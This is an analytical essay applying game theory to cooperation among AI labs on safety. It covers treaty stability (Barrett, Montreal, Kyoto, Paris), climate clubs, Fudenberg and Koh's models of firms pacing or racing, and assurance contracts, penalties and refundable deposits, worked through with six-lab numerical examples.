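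| Labs that withdraw | Payoff of each lab that withdraws | Payoff of the defaulter and any others still contributing | Discount factor δ needed to deter default | Would the withdrawing labs rather forgive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | None is high enough | No |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | None is high enough | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.78 | No |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.47 | Yes |

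Only the version with three labs passes both tests. Three units of work are still being done, so each lab that withdraws earns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 without doing any work. That is more than the 0.8 it would earn under full cooperation, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The defaulter gained 0.7 by defaulting and now earns −0.1 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.9 one round later. Defaulting is not worthwhile if 0.9δ is at least 0.7, so δ must be at least 0.78.

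Under the same condition, the defaulter does better by accepting its punishment. Refusing to contribute would gain it 0.7 but lead to another bad round, in which it would again lose 0.9. The condition also gives the two innocent contributors reason to keep contributing, provided the labs would punish either of them for stopping.

This threat requires more patience than grim trigger does. To keep cooperating, a lab that values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's would need about an 86 percent chance of another round. Under grim trigger, it would need a 52 percent chance if it believed the threat, which it might not.

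The scheme is weak because the two innocent labs also earn −0.1 during the punishment and would much rather forgive. Barrett considers partial punishments of this kind in an appendix and rejects them for that reason. He also shows that payments between the labs would not make the scheme work. Each of the three withdrawing labs gains only 0.1 from the punishment, while each of the two contributors loses 0.9, so the two could buy forgiveness for a little over 0.15 each, and the defaulter would gladly pay too.

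Other economists use a weaker standard, under which a punishment is credible if at least one party prefers it to forgiveness. The three-lab threat meets this standard. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) extends the idea to countries that can choose any level of emissions, and finds that a fully efficient agreement can always meet the weaker standard if δ is high enough.

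The right standard for AI labs depends on whether the labs that lose from a punishment could pay the others to cancel it. The six labs would also have to agree in advance which three withdraw. Withdrawing earns 0.9 and staying earns −0.1, so without assigned roles all five might withdraw, and then all five would want to forgive.

### What held the Montreal Protocol together

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 member states. The protocol is the obvious case against Barrett's pessimism, and he discusses it at length.

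The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A clause like this can make early members pivotal, since the treaty binds no one until enough states join. But once membership passes the minimum, one departure no longer undoes the agreement. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, and suggests that these clauses mainly help countries coordinate.

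The threat of trade restrictions did more to secure cooperation. The protocol bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members had never needed to impose the ban because the threat was enough. When Russia looked likely to miss its obligations, other members hinted at restricting its trade, which Barrett says also worked.

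Members could credibly threaten a trade ban because enforcing it protected them from leakage, in which CFC production moves from countries that stop to countries that carry on. A threat to resume making CFCs would have been less credible, because carrying it out would have increased their own citizens' risk of skin cancer.

Montreal, which DeSombre calls "remarkably particular", was also an easy case in one respect. Barrett argues that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. In the six-lab example, this would be a private return above 1, which leaves no temptation to free-ride. Rich countries still had to bring in poorer ones, partly by covering their costs through a fund, to which they had contributed 2.27 billion dollars by July 2007. Montreal is therefore weak evidence that the threat "we stop if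 you stop" can hold an agreement together, and better evidence that other sanctions can.

### Who followed Canada and the United States out

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. It did not threaten trade restrictions. Its main penalty required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. Barrett explains that this could not work because each country in effect had to punish itself. A country could insist on a generous limit for the next period before agreeing to it, or miss that limit as well.

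Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2005, its emissions were 30 percent above that target. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so it never faced even the nominal penalty for missing its target.

No other country left the Kyoto Protocol in response to Canada's withdrawal. In a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus blamed Kyoto's failure on countries dropping out one by one, without penalty, as cutting emissions became costly. He was right that there was no penalty, but "dropping out" is imprecise, since only Canada formally withdrew. The United States never ratified the protocol. Japan and Russia refused limits for the period after 2012, but they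 had announced this before Canada gave notice.

The clearest reaction to a defection came earlier, from countries that stayed in the treaty. Barrett reports that after the United States said it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land before they would ratify. They worried about losing industry to a country without emissions limits. They stayed in but promised less, which did not bring the United States back and reduced what the agreement achieved. Among labs, a similar response would be to keep a safety commitment while redefining what counts as meeting it.

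European governments made conditional offers several times. In 1992, the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other industrial countries adopted it too. The others refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto, Europe offered a 15 percent cut in emissions on similar terms, but other countries turned it down and Europe settled for 8 percent. Europe's threats were credible, since it did what it had said it would do both times. They failed because other governments preferred no tax and smaller cuts to contributing their own share.

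Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the second US exit took effect on January 27, 2026. The United States was then still the only country to have left.

This fits Barrett's account, in which members that still gain from cooperation carry on after a departure that isn't pivotal. Another possible explanation is that the remaining members had promised only what they would have done anyway, so they had no extra effort to withdraw. Barrett discusses a similar argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who think states comply with treaties so reliably because the treaties require so little of them. Membership is also a poor measure of effort, as the response to the American refusal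 to join Kyoto shows. Some governments may have stayed in the Paris Agreement but done less after the United States left.

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) distinguishes internal penalties, which use only the shared good, from external penalties, which take away something else the offender values. Withdrawing safety work is an internal penalty, and the Montreal Protocol's trade ban is an external one.

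Nordhaus finds much the same as Barrett when the only penalties are internal. In a simple version of his climate model, ten identical countries split into five pairs, and their carbon price is a fifth of what would be best for all ten. He calls this the small coalition paradox. As a coalition grows, its members make deeper cuts, so each has more to gain by leaving.

His remedy is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as 25 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a flat percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries as long as the agreed price is no more than about 50 dollars. He describes the club as an idealised blueprint that will never exist in pure form. The model assumes that governments pursue their national economic interest and leaves out party politics and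 ideology.

In the six-lab example, a lab gains 0.7 by staying out of an agreement that will continue without it, so a penalty above 0.7 would keep all six in. Suppose each member can reduce each outsider's payoff by 0.15 without reducing its own, perhaps by refusing to do business with it. An outsider facing four members loses 0.6 and stays out, but one facing five loses 0.75 and joins. Agreements of four and six labs are therefore stable, while an agreement of five grows or shrinks. Barrett describes the same pattern for treaties with trade sanctions, where countries want to join if enough others do. A club may therefore need help to grow beyond its first few members, even if it would hold together easily afterwards.

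Barrett doubts that tariffs could enforce a climate treaty as smoothly as the trade ban enforced the Montreal Protocol. Heavier tariffs are less credible because they also hurt the countries that impose them, and a country that thinks the agreement is unfair may retaliate. He contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the threat worked. After the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The European Union could hurt the United States without hurting anyone else, which is impossible when the threat is to withdraw a public good.

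### Is Barrett too pessimistic?

The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states comply with treaties mostly because they accept a norm of compliance, and that sanctions are rarely written into treaties, rarely used and rarely effective. Barrett grants this and assumes that every country that signs will comply, but he still gets the same small coalition, because no norm obliges a country to sign. If an agreement can stop countries from leaving, it can also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheating country can do is behave like one that has left.

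For AI labs, this suggests that a reputation for honesty helps less than it seems to, because a lab that always keeps its commitments can still decline to make any or openly withdraw one.

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens offered a more hopeful theory, showing that countries can sometimes share the costs of an agreement so that no group of them would reject it. Barrett objects that their result depends on punishments that nobody would want to carry out. His objection is strong if governments always act on their immediate joint interest, but weaker if they will accept a short-term loss to protect their reputation for carrying out threats, a possibility his model leaves out. The model also treats all countries as identical, as he acknowledges, and he says little about how far partial cooperation could go.

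### What carries over to a few labs

Having few labs helps cooperation less than one might expect, since Barrett's strict test allows only four participants in the example and even six labs would be too many. The important number is how many labs it takes to make the effort worthwhile.

Leakage probably matters more among labs than among governments. A country that leaves a climate treaty gains mostly by avoiding the cost of cutting emissions, but a lab that leaves a joint slowdown also gains a lead over the labs that stay. This lead can make the remaining labs' threat to speed up credible, even when every lab has joined. In the example, if one of the six labs leaves, the other five each gain 0.5 by continuing the slowdown. If the leaver's lead reduces each one's payoff by more than 0.5, and speeding up would cancel that loss, the five do better to speed up. Every lab is then pivotal, because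 its departure would end the slowdown, so an agreement among all six can hold if the labs notice a departure quickly enough.

Labs have fewer external penalties than governments do. They can't impose tariffs, though they can refuse to share findings with a lab that leaves. The number of countries also hardly changes, whereas a new AI developer can appear after the others have made their agreement and not be bound by it.

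Barrett warned against applying his theory carelessly to firms. Firms that may lawfully cooperate don't have to rely on threats alone, because they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it. The contract can even be written to take effect only if enough of them sign. Where the law forbids cooperation, firms can't negotiate openly, and he finds it less plausible that they would act in their joint interest. If labs can't talk after one of them defaults, they can't easily agree to forgive it, which makes a harsh withdrawal threat more believable. But they would also struggle to agree on the threat in the first place.

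## A model of two firms that pace because each could resume racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. A disaster would leave every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, but each still has reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning, and its cuts push the others to do the same. More teams and more enmity between them can add to the danger. Surprisingly, the risk in *Racing to the Precipice* can also rise as teams learn more about one another. Because each team chooses only once, it can't use what it learns to reward or punish a rival.

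The race changes if rivals can watch each other and adjust their speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and Andrew Koh, at Columbia, ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Neither firm in their model pays for safety research. Each can hold back its own speed, and its only threat is to stop holding back.

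### Speed, danger and profit

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any time. Its capability is its speed added up over time, so a firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. Pacing means developing at speed g, which keeps a firm's capability at the threshold.

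A disaster cannot happen while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, or risk per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. It depends only on the leader's position, so a follower can race without adding any danger.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. In the main example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. These firms are impatient relative to the model's unit of time, which has no calendar length. A profit one unit away counts for only 5 percent as much as the same profit now.

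Suppose the two firms start level on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a hazard of λ hangs over them, which works like an addition to the discount rate. As multiples of a firm's starting profit, the two plans are worth

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

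In the example, pacing is worth 0.400, and racing with a hazard of 0.9 is worth 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise with distance from the threshold and summarise it by an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. The calculations below use a constant hazard, which gives the same payoffs and is easier to follow.

### How dangerous the race must be

The two formulas imply that the firms are better off pacing together if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each gives up when both pace. This cutoff is 0.5 in the example. A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up by pacing when its rival's speed doesn't depend on its own. It is 1.0 in the example.

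Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem uses these cutoffs to divide the possible hazards into three ranges. It concerns equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. The table gives one or two hazards from each range. Pacing together is worth 0.400 in every row.

| Hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff from racing if the other keeps pacing regardless | Equilibria |
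|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.385 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can keep level firms pacing forever. A firm that races gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and here that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing. At a hazard of 0.4, two racing firms have a 33 percent chance of disaster within the first unit of time, and disaster is eventually certain. They race anyway because most of what they could lose is too far in the future to matter to them.

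Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that pace then give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 could pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher hazard and more patience also favour pacing, although patience does not affect the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. They also find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, if the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises steadily above it.

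### Who can afford to slow down first

Between the cutoffs, each firm wants to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races. Some executives have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper from two months earlier, reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but thought a joint pause would be very hard to enforce.

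A leading firm can gain by slowing down alone if its rival then slows down too, but it may lose a little if the rival keeps racing. Suppose a firm is at the threshold, 0.10 ahead of its rival, with a hazard of 0.9. If it paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff is 0.370 if both firms pace from then on, and 0.340 if both race. Racing from the start would have given it 0.345.

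The leader therefore loses only 0.005 by slowing down for a rival that always races, and gains 0.025 if the rival paces once it catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will pace. This assumes that the leader would notice immediately if the rival kept racing.

Firms that start level cannot run such a test at little loss. If one paces forever while the other races, the pacing firm's payoff is only 0.256, because the racing firm is then above the threshold. Only a leader can make the world safer by slowing down alone, which suggests that the leading lab is best placed to slow down first.

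### A threat that firms need only while they can believe it

When both firms pace at a hazard of 0.9, each gets 0.400. Each is still tempted to speed up, because it would get 0.417 by racing if its rival kept pacing regardless. The rival's ability to resume racing removes this temptation, since each firm gets only 0.345 when both race.

The firms can use this threat forgivingly or harshly. In the forgiving version, which Fudenberg and Koh use for their main theorem, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. If the firms are level and one speeds up, its rival matches it at once, so it gains no lead. If the two have gone only slightly past the threshold, both pause until safety catches up and then pace again.

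The harsh version is grim trigger, with a permanent race as the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this strategy can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as permanent racing. The result holds for any profit formula in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate of at least α and its rival's progress never benefits the firm.

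The condition on the hazard makes the threat to race credible. A firm that is level or behind will always want to race against a racing rival, because slowing down would reduce its profit without reducing the danger. But a leader on the threshold could escape the danger for a while by pacing. Suppose it paces for 0.2 units of time instead of racing. It ends up with 0.1 less capability, which cuts its later profits by 18 percent, but it avoids a hazard of 0.9 during that time, which makes it about 20 percent more likely to survive to any later date. On balance, pacing lowers its expected later profits by 2 percent, so it prefers to race and its threat is credible. If the hazard were 1.1, pacing for the same time would raise its expected later profits by 2 percent, so the leader would prefer to pace and its threat would not be credible.

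At a hazard of 1.1, firms keep pacing because they no longer need the threat to do so. A firm that raced while its rival kept pacing regardless would get 0.385, less than the 0.400 it gets by pacing. When a firm can't influence its rival, racing beats pacing if the hazard is below (1 − g)α and loses to it if the hazard is above. Firms need the threat only below this cutoff, which is also where they can believe it. This match between need and credibility is less exact when the hazard rises with distance, because grim trigger then requires even the highest hazard to be below the cutoff, although the forgiving version doesn't.

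Even at a high hazard, pacing is only one possible outcome. The theorem rules out both firms racing from every position, because a leader would want to slow down. But two firms that are level and can't see each other's current work may still both race, since neither could reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

The firms might still agree to forgive a default, and both would want to if they had overrun the threshold only briefly. With a hazard of 0.9, two level firms do better to pause and wait for safety if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they cover by racing together for about 0.12 units of time. Beyond that point, waiting would expose them to the danger for too long with no growth in profit, so both do better to keep racing, and the temptation to forgive no longer weakens the threat.

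The model is less useful to labs already well past the threshold because, by the same calculation, they profit more by continuing to race, even if both would have preferred to pace from the beginning.

### How long a default can stay hidden

So far, each firm has seen its rival's speed at every moment. To allow for secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's newest model stays internal for a fixed lag L. The model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

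A firm can then race for L units of time before its rival responds. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead because the rival can only match its speed. With a constant hazard, the payoff from this hidden start is

$$B(L)=U-(U-R)\,e^{-L/U},$$

where R is the payoff when both race and U is the payoff from racing against a rival that never responds. With no lag, the defaulter gets R. As the lag grows, its payoff rises towards U. Pacing holds as long as B(L) is no more than the 0.400 that pacing is worth.

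With a hazard of 0.9, U is 0.417 and R is 0.345, so the firms keep pacing if the detection lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. A firm that defaulted at that limit would be 0.30 ahead when its rival found out, and its profits would be 36 percent higher than in a level race. The longest tolerable lag falls to about 0.35 with a hazard of 0.8 and about 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6, so when the danger is moderate, a fairly short period of secrecy makes cheating profitable. Above the upper cutoff, the lag makes no difference because firms would pace without any threat.

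Anything that reveals internal progress sooner makes pacing easier to sustain, and Fudenberg and Koh mention embedding an evaluator in each lab as one way to do this. They also assume that an internal model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If it could cause a disaster before then, racing in secret would be less attractive, because the danger would arrive before the profits. But the rival would also be exposed to that danger before it knew the other firm was racing.

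A lag has a similar effect on the six-lab example. If the other five labs take four rounds to respond instead of one, grim trigger deters a default only if

$$\frac{0.8}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ \frac{1.5\,(1-\delta^{4})}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta^{4}\ge 0.467.$$

When defaults come to light only after a delay, the required discount factor rises from 0.47 to about 0.83. A lab that values next round's payoff at 0.9 of this round's would then need a 92 percent chance, each round, that another will follow, compared with 52 percent when defaults come to light at once. This means labs must value payoffs on the date when rivals could first respond almost half as much as payoffs today.

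### When one firm is far ahead

A leader that slows down loses its lead as its rival catches up. Whether it slows down depends on how long the rival would take to catch up. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29, and races forever if its lead is larger. At a lead of about 0.29, its profits are 2.4 times the follower's. With a hazard of 0.6, it races once its profits are more than about 14 percent above the follower's.

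A distant follower therefore has little to bargain with. It can't make the race more dangerous, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. It can't threaten to overtake either, since a firm that is behind never catches one that is racing. It can only offer to pace once it has drawn level, and the leader won't wait if that is too far off. So the follower has a reason to race even if it wants both firms to pace, because slowing down would lengthen the wait and make the leader less willing to stop.

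A laggard's threat to resume racing is therefore strongest when the laggard is close behind. An outsider who wanted both firms to pace might try to keep them close together, perhaps by encouraging the leader to share technology. The leader would not share it willingly. If it is 0.3 ahead, its payoff is 0.400 if it gives up its lead at once in return for joint pacing and 0.465 if it races on with its lead, on a scale where 1 is the profit each firm would earn if both had the leader's capability.

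In some markets, keeping firms close could give them stronger reasons to race, a drawback this model leaves out. In the model, extra capability raises a firm's profit by the same proportion whether its rival is close or distant. But in an example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms compete for shares of a prize, and a firm level with its rival gains more from a small advance than one far ahead.

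Observers might also misread a leader that means to cooperate. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, a leader already above it may do best to race a little further before pausing to let its rival catch up. Fudenberg and Koh plot such a path. At first, this path looks the same as the start of a permanent race, and a rival playing grim trigger would treat it as one.

### Why firms may prefer to stop second

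A shorter lag always helps firms that are already pacing, but it can hinder firms that are trying to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that race at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both firms have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level of capability at which a firm running alone would choose to stop. At that level, either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow at once. The same holds for any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and that the last one running will want to stop too.

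Now suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the rival finds out, a firm that has stopped falls behind and is still in danger. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which they race until disaster strikes. If detection is fast enough, they always stop eventually, but each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. While they wait for each other, they overshoot the level at which they would have stopped with perfect information.

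Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, so the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. When they have little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. This can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and that equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still.

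This seems to contradict the finding about lags among firms that pace, but the two models differ in what the firms detect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm detects that its rival has sped up, and the sooner it can respond, the less the rival gains. The firm in *Racing to Ruin* detects that its rival has stopped, and learning this quickly lets it benefit from the rival's restraint before it shows any itself. Better monitoring should therefore help labs keep an agreement, but it may not lead any of them to slow down first. Labs could avoid waiting for one another by all committing to stop at the same moment.

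### What the model assumes about firms and danger

The firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. The model's cutoffs therefore show how much danger it takes to deter a business that counts only its own losses, which may be far more than the public would accept. Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. If the sum of the discount rate and the hazard is less than α, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing in the danger zone than by pacing.

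*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion about shared danger. Its players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the harm enters every player's payoff and so doesn't discourage any of them in particular. The paper is about international rivalry, where actors may see coming second as an infinite loss. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave the same way when they are level with a rival that will race regardless. They can avoid the race only because a rival can respond to restraint and because their loss from coming second is limited, so a lab that expects the winner to take everything can't avoid it this way.

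In the model, safety also advances at a speed the firms can't change. In reality much of the progress comes from the labs' own research, as Gan assumes, and that brings back the free-rider problem. Two labs could keep to the agreed pace while each quietly let the other pay for safety research. With a hazard of 0.6, pacing is possible only if g is at least 0.4. If free-riding lowered g from 0.5 to below 0.4, racing would become the better choice for both labs and their agreement would collapse, although neither had sped up. A pact on speed probably needs to cover safety spending as well. But a lab that slows down has spare computing power, and using it for safety research would raise g and make pacing easier.

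The assumption of two firms matters most for trust. Suppose a lab believes that each rival is 95 percent likely to respond rationally. It can be fairly confident with one rival, but with five, as in the six-lab example, the chance that all of them respond rationally is only 77 percent if they are independent. In Gan's model, adding labs also makes each one race harder. A newcomer outside the agreement would pose no danger at first, because it starts behind, but the others could not keep pacing safely once it passed them.

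The model also assumes that the firms know the hazard exactly and agree on where the threshold is, whereas AI developers agree on neither. A lab could believe that its new model was below the threshold while its rival saw a clear breach, and under grim trigger that misunderstanding would start a permanent race. Disagreement about the hazard is harder to overcome. A firm that estimates the hazard at 0.4 expects a payoff of 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it will speed up even if it is certain that its rival would respond at once.

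## Pledges with refunds, deposits and penalties attached

The two racing firms could hold a slower pace only while each watched the other and was ready to speed up. If antitrust law allows competitors to sign one, a contract can reduce some of the guesswork by setting in advance when labs' promises bind and what a lab loses by breaking one.

### A contract that binds only if everyone signs

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others sign too, and otherwise returns their contributions. Economist Alex Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) uses the example of a dike that protects everyone nearby. If the contract needs every neighbour to sign, nobody can get the dike for free, because one refusal stops it from being built. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*,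 traces this result to a 1984 paper by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal and to Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that a simple scheme of voluntary contributions can lead to an efficient outcome, whereas earlier theory had used games so complicated that they seemed to need a central authority to impose them.

In the six-lab example, suppose the contract needs all six signatures. If every lab signs, each earns 0.8. If one refuses, the contract lapses, all six default and each earns 0, so the lab that refused loses 0.8. Without a contract, the other five would carry on and earn 0.5 each, while the lab that left would earn 1.5. This is why the stable coalition had only four members. The refund commits the other five to withdraw, even though they would all gain by going ahead.

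If one lab refuses the first contract, the others might still go ahead by signing a second one among themselves. The lab that refused gets 1.5 if they do and 0 if they don't, so it does better by refusing if it thinks the chance of a second contract is above 53 percent. To get it to sign, the other labs would have to convince it that they won't write a second contract.

Any lab that dislikes the deal can also block it for everyone. A lab that likes the deal can pretend otherwise and demand payment, up to 0.8 from each of the others if they have no fallback. The contract would also fail if one developer's government forbade it to sign.

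A lower threshold removes the veto but brings back free riding. Suppose the contract binds everyone who has signed once there are at least five signatures. If exactly five labs sign, they earn 0.5 each and the sixth earns 1.5, so every lab would rather be the one that doesn't sign. If they can't agree on which lab that will be, they may all end up signing with the same probability. That probability has to be 78 percent for a lab to expect to earn as much by signing as by refusing. The contract then takes effect only 61 percent of the time, and each lab earns 0.44 on average.

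### Paying labs to sign

Even when the contract requires all six labs to sign, they can fail to do so. A lab that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, so all six may refuse because each expects the others to.

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.05, a lab that signs gets 0.8 if the others all sign and 0.05 if they don't, while a lab that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is now better whatever the others do, and if all six labs see this, they all sign and the organiser pays no bonus. If one lab refuses regardless, the organiser owes the other five 0.25 in total. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pays 80 dollars towards a good worth 100 dollars to him. He gains 20 dollars if the project succeeds and collects the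 bonus if it fails.

These contracts have some experimental support. Cato Unbound cites a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the supply of public goods. On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok says that his later experiments with the same two economists also worked. However, Tabarrok invented the mechanism, and participants in an experiment, unlike a leading AI lab, have no lead over competitors to protect.

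The organiser also needs to know who values the good. According to *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, these contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. With only six labs there are fewer candidates to assess, but a contract that needs all of them fails if even one refuses. If each lab has an independent 90 percent chance of wanting the deal, all six want it only 53 percent of the time. Even with a small bonus, a lab that would give up a lead worth more than 0.8 does better to refuse.

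### Penalties that hurt only the defaulter

A lab that has signed a pledge may still not do the work. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes that players agree beforehand to destroy part of their own payoff if they default. In his example, two suspects agree that whoever confesses will serve six extra years. Both then stay silent and serve one year each, whereas without the agreement both would confess and serve five.

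A penalty slightly above 0.7 is enough for the six labs, since a lab never gains more than 0.7 by defaulting. Fligler shows that signing is then the best choice for everyone, provided the contract binds only if all sign. Unlike grim trigger, the penalty does not harm the five labs that kept their word, so they have no reason of their own to waive it. The defaulter might offer to pay them for a waiver, which is a good reason not to leave that decision to them.

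The fine is destroyed because, if it went to the five rivals as compensation, each would profit from accusing the sixth lab.

Fligler's strongest guarantee for public goods does not cover the six-lab example. It requires that two players gain by contributing even if nobody else does, but two labs contributing alone in this example would lose 0.4 each. If a government order stopped four labs from contributing, the contract would still make the other two contribute at a loss, so a real contract would need an escape clause. Some signers may also be unable to pay. Fligler suggests treating what they owe as a debt if everyone has agreed to this beforehand.

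### Deposits that come back at the end

If a lab has already paid a deposit, nobody has to collect a penalty from it after a breach. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) study a game in which players can build up deposits over several rounds. In each round, the players act, see what everyone else did, and then decide whether to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. After the last round, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player who broke the agreement.

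The scheme is meant for games with a known end, where threats to withdraw fail in the last round and so, by backward induction, in every earlier one. A deposit gives the players something to lose even in the last round.

One of the paper's examples is a public goods game with eight players, ten rounds and a discount factor of 0.95. The final refund must be at least as large as the gain from defaulting in the last round. If the private return is 0.3, as in the six-lab example, that gain is again 0.7, while each lab earns 1.4 a round when all contribute. If everyone would stop contributing after a breach, a lab can pay in the whole 0.7 in round nine and get it back one round later, losing only 0.035 to the delay.

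Stopping everything after one default is a drastic response, so Salizzoni and colleagues also let some players carry on contributing. The defaulter then keeps benefiting from their work. The paper finds that the refund must rise with the number who carry on and can fall when contributions are more valuable. Its formula for the minimum refund gives these values at a private return of 0.3:

| Labs that carry on after a breach | Defaulter's payoff in each later round | Minimum refund at the end |
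|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 8.9 |

As the number of labs rises to four, the minimum refund stays the same but the labs have to start paying earlier. With four labs carrying on, a defaulter loses only 0.2 a round, and a lab would rather default than pay in more than about 0.16 at a time. It therefore has to start paying by round five to build up 0.7.

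If five labs carry on, a defaulter earns 1.5 a round, compared with 1.4 for cooperating. Gradual deposits can't prevent this, because a lab would default in the first round, before it had deposited anything. The labs could combine the deposit with an assurance contract, so that no lab starts until all eight have deposited 2.2 each. A higher private return would also help, because at 0.4 the minimum refund with five labs carrying on drops to 0.6.

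Deposits make up for the lack of future rounds in a game that ends, but players who value later rounds too little to cooperate in an endless game still won't cooperate. The refund must also be large enough to matter when it arrives. If the labs expect that in the last round somebody will build a system that earns far more than all earlier profits, getting a deposit back afterwards is a weak incentive.

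### Honest refusal and broken promises

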